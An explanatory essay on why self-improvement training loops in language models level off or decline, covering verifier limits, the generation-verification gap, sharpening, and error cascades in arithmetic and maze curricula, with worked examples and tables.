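# Why self-improvement loops in language models stall, and what outside input restarts them

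## What a self-improvement loop is and what counts as a ceiling

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. A self-improvement loop trains such a model on problems, answers or grades that the model produced itself, then repeats the process with the retrained model. One pass of generating data, filtering it and retraining is called a round. The method is attractive partly because people who can write hard problems and check the solutions are scarce and expensive, while a model can do both around the clock. If each round makes the model a little better at producing its own training material, the next round starts with a better model, and it is not obvious where the improvement should stop.

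In practice, improvement tends to stop early. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described an early and much-copied loop of this kind, to be repeated "until the performance plateaus". In *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023), rounds after the first added little in mathematics and made the models worse at programming. *EvoCoT* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported gains for two rounds and none in the third. In *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), ten rounds of one well-known loop left the model performing well below where it started. The question is why a procedure that works in the first round stops working a few rounds later, even though it hasn't changed.

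### One problem, one round

A self-improvement loop has four parts: a source of problems, a way of generating answers, a way of grading or filtering them, and retraining. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) allows teacher models, verifiers and other outside components, provided that the loop runs without continuing human annotation. Most published loops have outside help in at least one of the four parts.

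In one problem from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, Jeanette can juggle three objects and adds two more each week, and the task is to find how many she can juggle after five weeks. The answer is 13. People wrote this problem and its answer key. In some loops, a model acting as proposer writes the problems instead.

The solver, which is the model in its answering role, then writes out several solutions. They differ because the software picks each next fragment of text at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. Suppose that five of eight solutions reach 13 and the other three reach 11 because they count four weekly increases instead of five. Liu and colleagues print an attempt in which Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with seven billion adjustable parameters, made this mistake. It computed 3 + 2 × 4 = 11 and kept that answer, although the prompt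 had supplied the answer 13.

The verifier is whatever decides if an answer is right. With an answer key, a short program compares the final numbers, and the filter keeps the five solutions that end in 13. The program checks only the last line, so it also accepts a solution that reaches 13 by bad reasoning. Without a key, many loops use a majority vote. The most frequent of the eight answers becomes the pseudo-label, an answer treated as correct for training although nobody has checked it. Here that answer is again 13, so the filter keeps the same five solutions. If 11 had been the most frequent answer, it would have become the pseudo-label, and the training round would have reinforced the model's mistake in counting weeks.

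A model can learn from its own majority answers in place of an answer key because they are often more accurate than its single answers. Singh and colleagues put Google's PaLM 2-L through three rounds of their loop. The model then solved 41.9% of the test problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, when it gave one answer per problem, and 48.82% when they took the majority over 64 answers.

### What retraining does to the model

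The simplest form of retraining is fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. In the juggling example, it adjusts the parameters to make the five kept solutions more probable. The training maximises the average of *r* · log *p(y|x)*, where *x* is a problem, *y* is a solution, *p(y|x)* is the model's probability of writing that solution, and *r* is the grade (1 if the filter keeps the solution, 0 if not). The three solutions ending in 11 have *r* = 0, so they add nothing to the average and the model gets no signal that they were wrong. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, the whole problem adds nothing. According to Zelikman and colleagues, this is why their basic loop stops. Once the model solves no new training problems, another round has nothing new to train on.

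Reinforcement learning also makes use of the failures. Most recent loops use a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. *DeepTrans* (2025), a paper on machine translation, describes GRPO as sampling a group of answers to each question, without the separate "critic" model that an older method, PPO, uses to estimate how good an answer should be. GRPO instead compares each answer with the rest of its group. In the standard form, an answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the group's standard deviation. If right answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and five out of eight are right, the average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each right answer gets an advantage of roughly +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with a cap on how far one step can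 move the model and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy.

If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing from the problem. In a loop built on GRPO, the solver therefore learns only from problems it sometimes, but not always, gets right, and the supply of these problems changes as the solver changes.

Researchers usually report progress as pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. For a problem the model solves one time in five, pass@1 is 20%, while pass@8 is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. A large gap between the two means the model can already find the solution but does not do so reliably.

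### From STaR to models that write their own problems

The self-improvement loop predates chatbots. *LongZero* (2026) traces learning without human data to AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself. STaR brought the loop to language models in 2022, with people still supplying the questions and answers and the model supplying the reasoning in between. In 2023, ReST generated a large batch of outputs, scored them, and fine-tuned the model several times, raising the score needed to keep an output each time. Later that year, Singh and colleagues simplified the scoring to a right-or-wrong filter in ReST-EM. In 2024, *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, by Yuan, Pang and colleagues, had the model do the grading too. Llama 2 70B scored its own answers out of five, then trained on pairs of its best and worst. Writing the problems was the last part that models took over.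 In 2025, *Absolute Zero*, by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, had one model invent and solve programming puzzles while a Python interpreter checked both the puzzles and the answers. R-Zero, from the same year, replaced the interpreter with majority votes.

### Plateau, decline, continued rise

Published loops end in one of three ways, which take some care to tell apart. The loop of Liu and colleagues shows the model a problem and its answer, asks for reasoning that connects the two, and then trains the model to finish the solution from less and less of that reasoning. They started from models already trained with ordinary GRPO. The average scores over six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, were as follows.

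| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 63.6 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2 | 52.2 | 53.5 | 52.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 19.5 | 20.2 | 20.4 | 19.3 |

The middle row shows a plateau. Its average fell in round three, but two of the six benchmarks are so small that three questions (one on AIME 2024 and two on AMC 2023) account for more than the whole drop. The bottom row, where the same method ran for the same three rounds on a different model, shows what looks like the start of a decline. Llama's score on GSM8K fell from 80.5 to 73.3, which means it solved about 95 fewer of the 1,319 test problems.

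ReST-EM shows the same split between subjects. On MATH, PaLM 2-L improved from 41% in round two to 41.9% in round three. On APPS, a set of programming tasks, results got worse in round two. Scores on the training problems rose steadily throughout, and Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the model was learning the particular problems rather than the skill. APPS had only 2,342 training problems, against 7,500 in MATH. The later rounds in mathematics still helped, since a single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3%, slightly less than two or three ordinary rounds.

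*ImProver 2* (2026), which trains a model to restructure formal proofs, reports most of its gains within two or three rounds, after which results level off or decline. It attributes this to saturation, meaning that the model has already learned the common rewrites that help most, and later rounds produce narrower and noisier ones.

A decline after a peak is clearest in long runs. In a ten-round test by Li and colleagues, R-Zero rose from 46.17 to 49.10 by round three, then fell to 34.60 by round ten. *Better, Faster* (2026) extended STaR and ReST-EM to five rounds on medical exam questions with a small model, and both improved before getting worse. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) lists further cases, including one in which accuracy rose and then collapsed during reinforcement learning on code, and stopping early recovered part of the lost accuracy.

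Declines are probably more common than the headline tables show, because a team can go back to its best saved version and many papers report only that version. The main comparison by Li and colleagues does this too. R-Zero scores 49.10 there, and its collapse appears only in their ten-round curve.

Some loops are still improving when the experiment stops. Yuan and colleagues found that a judge preferred their model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 9.94% of the time after round one, 15.38% after round two and 20.44% after round three. They expect the effect to saturate in real-world settings. *MM-Zero* (2026), a loop for models that read images, reports that average accuracy was still improving at round five, when it reached 56.6%. *Better, Faster* reports that its improved loop also gained in all five rounds, but by less each time, and takes this as a sign of an upper bound. These results are weak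 evidence for open-ended improvement, because R-Zero was also improving at round three and would have counted as a success if the run had stopped there.

### What makes a ceiling fresh

A ceiling is the level at which further rounds of an unchanged loop bring no gain. It depends on the combination of model, problems, filter and training method. If someone changes one of these from outside, the loop may improve again and then level off at a new ceiling.

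STaR is an early example of adding outside input to a loop. When the model failed a problem, Zelikman and colleagues showed it the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led there, and added the result to the training data with the hint removed. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the loop ended at 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. On GSM8K, the hints made little difference (10.1% without, 10.7% with). In an experiment on addition, the researchers introduced longer numbers at round 20. Accuracy on the original lengths then improved quickly, though training seemed to become less stable.

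The levelling-off is clearer in the experiment by Li and colleagues, who added checks against faulty and repetitive problems to R-Zero. The altered loop reached 51.64 within five rounds and 51.92 after ten, so the last five rounds added only 0.28 points. The outside input was a set of labels from a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, used to teach the solver to recognise faulty problems before the loop began. That preparation alone raised the base model's score only from 46.17 to 47.07. The comparison with the original R-Zero is good evidence that the altered loop has a higher ceiling. Because the two loops were separate runs, it doesn't show whether the same change would rescue a model that had already collapsed.

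Errors in the answer key can also cause part of a ceiling, because a problem with a wrong key stays unsolved no matter how many rounds the loop runs. Liu and colleagues checked by hand the training problems that stayed unsolved in every round and found that more than 30, about a tenth of the total, had wrong keys.

A plateau within a single round is different from a ceiling. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025), a model searches for programs that solve visual puzzles. With a fixed seven-billion-parameter model, more search stops helping after about 5,200 attempts, but retraining the model on what it found raises the limit. Retraining is already one of the loop's four parts, so the higher limit required no outside input and is not a new ceiling in the sense used here.

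### Retraining one model and building the next one

"Self-improvement" also refers to a much larger process in which AI systems help a laboratory build their successors. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 papers and counted the two kinds separately, with 340 on models that train on their own output and 139 on AI that does research. Their main example of the second kind is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes programs and keeps those that score well on an automatic test. Its discoveries included faster routines for matrix multiplication and better scheduling in data centres, which Google used in its own AI infrastructure. These gains help the next model by making computation more efficient, without any model having to train on its own answers. The survey also cites Anthropic's figure that its Claude models were writing over 80% of the code the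 company merged by May 2026, while people still decided which research problems to pursue.

Evidence about the first kind of loop does not necessarily apply to the second. A ceiling is the limit of a loop that stays unchanged, but a laboratory changes its data, tests and hardware from one model to the next, often because the old ones have stopped helping. The experiments also use small models, mostly with one to eight billion parameters, though Llama 2 70B and PaLM 2-L are exceptions. A plateau in round three in such small models does little to settle the debate over how fast AI could improve AI. A laboratory's steady progress also does not show that a closed loop would keep improving if people stopped adding to it.

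Chen and colleagues argue that every kind of self-improvement is limited by its evaluator, the signal that determines what counts as better, and that there is no dependable evaluator yet for choosing research directions. If they are right, some of the problems that stall a small loop could also arise in a laboratory wherever results are hard to check. Testing this would require evidence from laboratories, and according to the survey, outsiders can observe only what the laboratories choose to publish.

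## How much a model can gain by choosing among its own answers

In the juggling example, the model retrained on its own solutions, so it learned nothing new about juggling. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) starts from the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory which implies that no form of self-training can create information the model doesn't already contain. But a loop can make that information easier to reach. If a model can recognise a solution it finds only occasionally, training can make that solution its usual answer.

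Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a sudoku. Similarly, calculating the probability that a language model gives to a finished answer is easy, but finding its most probable answer can be hard. Suppose a model begins an answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, it has two equally likely continuations, so each of those full answers has a probability of 30%. After B, it continues the same way 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. A program that picks the most likely fragment at each step starts with A and misses the most probable answer. Huang and colleagues show that finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for every model.

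### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, made this asymmetry measurable. Let *J(f)* be the average accuracy of a solver *f*. A judge *g*, which may be the same model with a different prompt, scores the solver's answers, and the scores determine how much weight each answer gets. Let *f[g]* stand for the solver's answers after this reweighting. The generation–verification gap is then

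gap(*f*, *g*) = *J(f[g])* − *J(f)*

In one illustration, the problem is to work out how much Weng earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. Three of the solver's five answers reach the correct $10. The judge accepts two of those three, along with a wrong answer that adds a bonus that isn't in the problem. Accuracy is 66.7% among the accepted answers, compared with 60% among all five, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

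The gap is measured before retraining, which matters because retraining can raise scores for other reasons. Two of the models that Song and colleagues retrained gained more in the first round than the gap could explain, because they had also learned to write answers in the required format.

A model that is already 99% accurate can't have a gap above one percentage point, however well it judges its own answers. The relative gap corrects for this by dividing the gain on each problem by the room left for improvement, then averaging the results.

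Song and colleagues measured both gaps in Qwen, Llama and Yi base models (models not yet trained as assistants) with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 answers per problem and judged every answer once. In the multiple-choice method, an answer's score was the probability the model gave to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In other methods, the model reasoned in writing before giving a verdict or a mark out of ten, or compared answers in a knockout tournament. The results for Qwen-2 on GSM8K, using marks out of ten, were as follows (in per cent, with the gap in percentage points).

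| Model size | Accuracy | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 1.5B | 48.8 | 2.8 | 10.0 |
| 7B | 76.4 | 2.0 | 13.7 |
| 72B | 81.7 | 2.1 | 14.3 |

The gap itself shows no clear trend, but the relative gap rises with the computation used for pretraining, the initial training on general text. Song and colleagues conjecture that each tenfold increase in computation adds about the same amount to the relative gap. I would not extrapolate far from this, because some families contain only three models, and in Qwen-1.5 the 7B model has a smaller relative gap than the 4B one (5.5% against 6.9%). The trend also did not appear in two of the three families of assistant-trained models they checked.

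Pairing solvers with different judges separates the effect of solving ability from that of judging ability. For the 7B Qwen-2 solver, the gap was −1.4 points with the 0.5B model as judge, 2.0 with itself and 5.3 with the 72B model. With the 7B model as judge, the gap shrank from 5.1 points for the smallest solver to 1.0 for the largest. Better solvers make mistakes that are harder to spot, so a fixed judge becomes less useful as the solver improves.

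The way researchers ask for a judgement also affects the gap. The 14B Qwen-1.5 model had a gap of −5.6 points with one version of the multiple-choice method and +1.8 when it reasoned before giving a yes-or-no verdict. For the 7B model, keeping only answers that passed both tests gave a gap of 9.0 points, compared with 7.5 and 4.0 when each test was used alone. A loop can therefore level off while the model can still make useful judgements that its filter doesn't use.

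### Tasks where the gap is missing

On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, none of the 21 models had a gap above 0.8 points, and many had negative gaps. Song and colleagues suggest that checking adds little because a model has either learned a fact or it hasn't. For this task, they report only multiple-choice judging, their less stable method.

Newer evidence complicates that explanation. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on invented facts and found that the models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. The gap usually closed with enough exposure. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a similar gap on basketball scores from around 2013. It gave the right score half the time, but accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

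So half-learned facts can have a gap, but a loop may not be able to use it. The experimenters supplied the wrong answers in these tests, whereas a loop's judge has to reject wrong answers that the same model has just produced, which are likely to be the ones it rates as most plausible. Davidson and colleagues did not test self-improvement methods.

A sudoku solution is easy to check in principle, but the check may still be too hard for a particular model. On 4-by-4 puzzles, most models gained nothing useful by choosing among their own answers. The 72B Qwen-2 model was an exception. It solved 8.8% of the puzzles, but 25.8% of the answers it accepted were right. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in pretraining but few checked sudokus. Open-ended questions are difficult because several lines of reasoning can look acceptable. In *On the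 Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a small model gained about 10% from training on logic puzzles, but only 1.6% and 2.9% on two mathematics tests after training on open-ended prompts.

### Sharpening

When Song and colleagues repeatedly retrained Qwen-1.5 models on the models' own accepted answers, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds on GSM8K and after four on MATH. Larger models did not take noticeably longer than smaller ones.

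Huang and colleagues offer an account of what happens in such a loop, which they call sharpening. Training concentrates the model's probability on the answers it already rates most highly. In the simplest version, the rating is the probability that the original model gives to the whole answer, and the target for a problem *x* is

*y\*(x)* = the answer *y* that maximises log *p(y|x)*

The original model determines this target before retraining begins. Sharpening is complete once the retrained model nearly always gives *y\**, and its answers are then only as good as the original model's top-ranked answers.

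One experiment tested whether a model's most probable answers are any good by sampling 50 answers per problem and keeping the most probable. Across seven models and six tasks, this always beat picking an answer at random. It often beat choosing the most probable token at each step, but sometimes did worse, either because the model was too weak for its probabilities to be a useful guide to quality or because short answers are more probable and leave out the reasoning. Most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 samples.

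Fine-tuning on the selected answers can build this gain into the model. It raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19% on MATH and 1.8% on GSM8K, compared with picking the most likely token at each step. These figures probably overstate the typical gain, because Huang and colleagues chose pairs of models and tasks that had already looked promising and reported the best saved version from each run.

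Sampling also limits what the loop can find. If the original model gives the answer it rates highest with probability *p*, it needs about 1/*p* attempts on average to produce that answer once. Huang and colleagues average 1/*p* over all problems and prove that, in the worst case, any sampling-based method needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to this average. In their experiments, though, 50 attempts nearly always included a correct answer. The models could produce better answers than they could identify, so the judge limited improvement more than sampling did.

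### Why the loop approaches a ceiling

To see how the judge sets that limit, suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each problem in a set. On 80% of the problems, its judge accepts right answers three times as readily as wrong ones. On the other 20%, some misunderstanding leads it to accept wrong answers three times as readily as right ones. Each round retrains the model until its answers match the accepted ones exactly.

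The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If the judge accepts right answers with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*, filtering multiplies the odds by *a/b*. Suppose this ratio is 3 in 80% of cases and 1/3 in the other 20%. A 40% chance of being right is odds of 2 to 3, which become 2 to 1 (67%) when multiplied by 3 and 2 to 9 (18%) when divided by 3. The average after one round is 0.8 × 67% + 0.2 × 18%, or about 57%.

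| Round | Accuracy where the judge favours right answers | Accuracy where it favours wrong answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 67% | 18% | 57% |
| 2 | 86% | 7% | 70% |
| 3 | 95% | 2% | 76% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The ceiling on accuracy is the share of problems on which the judge favours right answers. The starting accuracy and the factor of three affect only how fast the loop reaches that ceiling. If the judge favoured right answers on just 30% of the problems, the same loop's accuracy would fall from 40% towards 30%.

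The generation–verification gap in this example shrinks from 17 points to 13 and then to 6, although the judge never changes. It shrinks because the solver increasingly repeats one answer per problem, so the judge has fewer different answers to choose from. A gap of zero in a real loop therefore does not prove that the solver has become as good as its judge.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a similar rule for reinforcement learning. Wrong answers die out if the verifier accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, and they take over if the reverse is true. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested this prediction with program tests that were too lenient but still better than chance. Across three model families, wrong answers became rarer in one and held steady in the other two, which only partly supports the prediction. The rewards for wrong answers were concentrated on certain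 tasks, which an average over all problems would hide.

The example makes an important simplification by treating all wrong answers alike. Suppose that for one problem the judge accepts the right answer 60% of the time, the common wrong answer 20% of the time, and a rare wrong answer, which the solver initially gives once in a hundred attempts, 90% of the time. If the solver starts at 40% accuracy, it reaches 88% by round three. But the ratio of rare wrong answers to right answers grows by half every round, and by round ten accuracy is back down to 41%. This is one way a loop's accuracy can rise and then fall without any change in the judge. For accuracy to hold up over many rounds, the judge has to accept the right answer more often than any wrong answer the solver might give.

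### If the judge improves along with the solver

In a real loop, the solver and the judge are often the same model, so a round of training might improve both. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, give equations for this case. Let *S* be the model's average uncertainty about its ordinary answers (the negative logarithm of their probability), and *V* its uncertainty about the answers it selects as judge. Lower values stand for greater ability. With *G* = *S* − *V*, the equations are

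d*S*/d*t* = −α(*kG* − *b*)

d*V*/d*t* = −β(*kG* − *b*)

Here *t* is training time, *k* and *b* are constants, and α and β set how fast the solver and the judge improve. Both draw on the same gap, and the model assumes that α is larger than β. The gap then shrinks exponentially, at rate *k*(α − β), until it reaches *b/k*. If *D* is the part of the initial gap above that level, the solver's uncertainty ends at

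*S*(∞) = *S*(0) − α*D*/(α − β)

If the judge never improves, β is zero and the solver's total gain is *D*. A judge that improves half as fast as the solver doubles that gain, and one that improves nine-tenths as fast multiplies it by ten. The equations predict a ceiling only if the judge improves more slowly than the solver, because the gap would never close if the two improved equally fast.

Sun and colleagues fitted exponential curves to ten passes of training and found a close match for Phi-4-mini, whose accuracy on the MATH training problems rose from 30% to 45%. The match is limited support, since many processes that level off would fit such a curve. The judge's score also comes from the solver's own answers, so it improves whenever the solver becomes more confident, even if the judge is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

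More direct tests suggest that judging does lag behind solving. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems, then had them judge another model's solutions. Accuracy at judging went from 45.6% to 46.0% in the smallest model, fell from 59.8% to 55.2% in the next, and rose from 64.5% to 68.8% in the largest. Training the models to judge instead raised all three to between 62% and 70%, and improved their solving about as much as training them to solve did. But that training used an answer key to mark their judgements, so it brought in outside information. Song and colleagues used no answer key in their experiments, and the gap still closed even though the newly retrained model was the judge in every round.

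Some loops train the judge along with the solver. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) found that a frozen judge made more errors as the solver improved, while updating both together reduced the errors and gave better results on all five benchmarks. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) alternated between improving a judge of mathematical proofs and using it to train the solver. To keep the judge ahead of the solver, it spent extra computation on checking the harder proofs and trained the judge on the resulting labels, with no human annotation at that stage. This can work if many checks of a proof are more reliable than one, because the judge then learns from labels that are more accurate than its own single checks. The limit on improvement becomes the point where the extra checking is no longer right more often than wrong.

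In the odds example, a judge that becomes more decisive on the problems it already gets right only speeds up the approach to 80%. To raise that ceiling, it has to start favouring right answers on problems where it used to favour wrong ones. At the start, eight attempts at one of those problems include a right answer 98% of the time, but after three rounds of training on the wrong answers, that falls to about 18%. A judge that improves only then will usually find no right answer to accept.

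## How errors build up when each round trains on harder problems

A loop that reuses the same problems eventually runs out of mistakes that its judge can remove. One remedy is to make the problems harder as the solver improves. For example, a model that can add ten-digit numbers answers some eleven-digit sums, trains on its own answers, and then moves on to twelve digits. But nobody checks the eleven-digit answers. Any mistakes in them become training data and start an error cascade, in which the retrained model makes more mistakes at twelve digits, and after a few rounds most of the answers it trains on may be wrong.

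### SECToR

Zhang and Parkes (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Is a Policy Improvement Operator*, called the problem "error avalanching" and built a loop, SECToR, to limit it. They started with a 582-million-parameter version of ByT5, a model that reads text byte by byte, which could hardly add. They used correct examples to teach it a fast way and a slow way to add numbers of up to six digits. The model writes the whole sum at once in the fast way, while in the slow way it adds the last digits and removes them, which leaves a shorter problem. Only the slow way worked almost perfectly on numbers one digit longer than any in training, so the loop could use slow addition to produce labels for fast addition.

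For each new sum, the model removed one digit and guessed the rest, then removed a second digit and guessed again, until it had five guesses. The most frequent guess became the pseudo-label. A mistake in the fourth step could affect only the last two guesses, so the most frequent guess could still be correct. The model also solved both *a* + *b* and *b* + *a*, and the loop discarded the problem if the two answers differed.

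With these checks, the model went from 6 digits to 28 in 22 rounds, then failed to complete the 29-digit round. Fast addition in the last saved version was at least 98% accurate up to 29 digits, but only 88% at 30, 52% at 32 and zero from 35 onwards. A 300-million-parameter version started with correct examples of up to eight digits and stopped at 24. Zhang and Parkes think accumulated errors ended the training and suggest that a larger model or a stricter check might get further. Earlier loops had stalled after a few rounds at most, so the checks considerably delayed the build-up of errors without preventing it.

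### One step of difficulty per round

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) tried a simpler loop on a much smaller model, with 14 million parameters and no earlier training on text. The model was first trained on millions of easy problems with correct answers. In each later round, a program wrote 50,000 problems one step harder, the current model answered them, and training continued on the answers. Half of the training examples in each round came from the newest batch and half from earlier ones, including the original problems with correct answers.

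Depending on the task, a step may be one more digit, one more character to copy, or one more move between the start and end of a maze.

| Task | Range with correct answers | Without a filter | With a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse addition | 1–16 digits | Near-perfect to 100 digits | Not needed |
| Copying or reversing strings | 1–10 characters | Perfect beyond 120 characters | Not needed |
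| Forward addition | 1–10 digits | Collapse within ten rounds | Above 98% to 70 digits |
| Multiplication | Up to 5 by 5 digits | 13.7% on 6 by 6 after 7 rounds | Near-perfect to 9 by 9 at round 31 |
| Mazes with 30 junctions | Up to 9 moves | Collapse | Successful up to 30 moves |

Reverse addition is ordinary addition with every number written backwards, units first. The model needs only two digits of the problem and the previous carry to write each digit of the answer, however long the numbers are. In forward addition, the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry that starts at the far right, so the amount of relevant input grows with the length of the numbers. The unfiltered loop worked for reverse addition but failed for forward addition, even though the sums are the same.

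Random test problems also overstate the model's accuracy, because long chains of carries are rare in random sums. Lee and colleagues tested such chains separately after ten rounds. The reverse model's accuracy stayed near-perfect when a carry ran through 20 digits, while the forward model's dropped to 80%.

### Two filters that need no answer key

When the model failed on a longer problem, its answer was often too short. In multiplication, it writes out a partial product for each digit of the second number and adds them up, and many wrong answers were missing one of these steps. Length filtering therefore compares each answer with the longest one in the same batch and discards any that are shorter by more than a set amount, which was ten characters for multiplication and two for forward addition. The sum of two 20-digit numbers has 20 or 21 digits, so if the longest answer in the batch has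 21, the filter removes answers with 18 digits or fewer and keeps every right one. It also keeps any wrong answer of about the right length.

The other filter is voting across models. Lee and colleagues trained five copies of the multiplication model from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four of the five agreed on it. The copies' accuracy on larger numbers varied widely. On 5-by-6-digit problems it averaged 31%, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were right.

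Voting improves accuracy this much because each problem has one right answer and many wrong ones, so models that make different mistakes rarely agree on a wrong answer. Voting also discards many problems. If each copy had an independent 31% chance of being right on every problem, four or more would be right on only about 3.5% of them. Real models tend to succeed on the same problems, so the true share is probably higher, but the problems that pass are still likely to be the easier ones.

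By round seven, voting had helped more than length filtering, and the two together gave near-perfect results on 6-by-6 multiplication. Without voting, a single model that labelled five times as many problems per round did worse than one that labelled the usual number. Voting worked less well on larger numbers when all five copies trained on the same self-labelled data, which suggests that their agreement is informative only if they stay different. Voting also requires training five models per round instead of one.

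In the maze experiments, all three models had to agree. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one route between two junctions that never doubles back, and a program can easily check a proposed route. Lee and colleagues compared voting with such a program. Voting did about as well as checking both the moves and the destination, even though it used no information from outside the models. Checking only that every move was possible helped much more than checking only that the route ended in the right place. When the mazes grew by three junctions per round instead, voting kept label accuracy above 99.7%.

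### Why errors need not compound

Going from 16 digits to 100 takes 84 rounds. If each round kept only 99% of the previous round's label accuracy, about 43% (0.99⁸⁴) would remain at the end. A loop that could only lose accuracy would have to keep about 99.99% of it each round to finish at 99%. The near-perfect results on reverse addition therefore mean that either the rounds introduced almost no errors or a model trained on partly wrong labels can become more accurate than those labels.

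Lee and colleagues tested the second explanation by putting wrong labels into the reverse-addition data at round 5 or round 20, then letting the loop run for five more rounds. The model's accuracy crashed only when the errors exceeded a threshold, which was higher at round 20 than at round 5. In a related test, they let a model train for eight rounds, then replaced labels in its next batch, the 19-digit sums, with random numbers of the right length. Performance on 19 and 20 digits held up even when 80% of that batch was wrong.

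A model can learn from a batch containing random labels because those labels share no pattern, while the correct ones all follow a rule that also fits the shorter sums. Errors with a pattern, in which one to three digits near the end were missing or the last three digits were changed by one, did more damage. The model's own mistakes look much like these, since most of its wrong digits were off by one and missing digits clustered near the end of the answer. Labels from the model also did more harm than random labels of similar accuracy, so the 80% figure overstates how much error a real loop can tolerate.

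Retraining did not correct the model's individual mistakes. Its accuracy on the 19-digit problems it had labelled wrongly fell further in later rounds. It had memorised the wrong answers, yet it could still solve new problems of the same length and longer. The number of wrong examples also mattered. Adding more self-labelled 11-digit data made performance worse when the starting model was below 98% accuracy on 11-digit sums, but had no clear effect when the starting model was more accurate.

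A made-up rule shows how a loop can tolerate some errors and still collapse. Suppose harder problems add wrong labels at a fixed rate each round, and earlier errors add ten times the square of the previous round's share of wrong labels. Because of the squaring, errors have little effect on the next round while they are rare but a large one once they are common. If 5% of the labels are wrong and the harder problems add 1%, the next round has 1% + 10 × 0.05², or 3.5%, wrong.

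| Round | Wrong labels with 1% new errors, starting at 5% | With 1% new errors, starting at 10% | With 3% new errors, starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 13.1% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 34.0% | 7.4% |
| 6 | 1.1% | 100% | 10.2% |
| 8 | 1.1% | 100% | 20.8% |

With 1% new errors, the loop recovers if the starting share of errors is below about 9% and collapses otherwise. With more than 2.5% new errors, it collapses from every starting point, though the first few rounds can look healthy. This may be what happened in SECToR, which had 22 good rounds and then ended abruptly. A filter can keep the loop below its threshold by reducing the share of wrong labels that reach training, and a smaller step in difficulty can do so by reducing the rate of new errors.

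*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that errors need not compound in a much simplified model. The task is like following a ball under a row of cups as someone shuffles them, with the model writing down the ball's position after every shuffle. A one-layer model first learns from correct answers to follow one shuffle, then two. After that, it trains on its own answers. Each stage doubles the length it can handle, so ten stages would increase the length about a thousandfold. Accuracy stays near-perfect up to the longest sequence the set-up allows.

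Two features of the proof help explain this result. First, the labels are the model's most probable answers, so a model that gives the right position a probability of 90% produces the same label as one that gives it 99%, and its uncertainty does not pass into the next round's data. Second, the part of the model that applies a single shuffle stays fixed after the first stage, and later training only improves the model's ability to find the right shuffle in a longer list. Real models lack this protection, because retraining can change everything they have learned.

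### When the length filter fails

The success on forward addition turned out to depend on the starting model. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Compositional Self-Improvement* with a model of about the same size, the same length filter and the same schedule of one extra digit per round. Their model had trained on correct sums of three to seven digits and was already accurate at eight. It learned nine-digit addition in the first round but nothing longer in the remaining 15 rounds.

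From ten digits on, most of its labels were wrong but had the right length, so the filter kept them. Shin and colleagues conclude that such a loop can go only as far as the model generalises beyond its training range, which is hard to know in advance. Lee and colleagues' model was trained on many more correct sums, with up to ten digits. The two results are compatible, but the later one shows that length filtering does not always stop error cascades.

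An alternative is to build labels for hard problems from answers to easier ones. To label 1133 + 2244, the model solves 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77, and a program joins the two answers into 3377. Starting from the same models, this loop reached 23-digit numbers in eight rounds, with at least 97% accuracy at every length.

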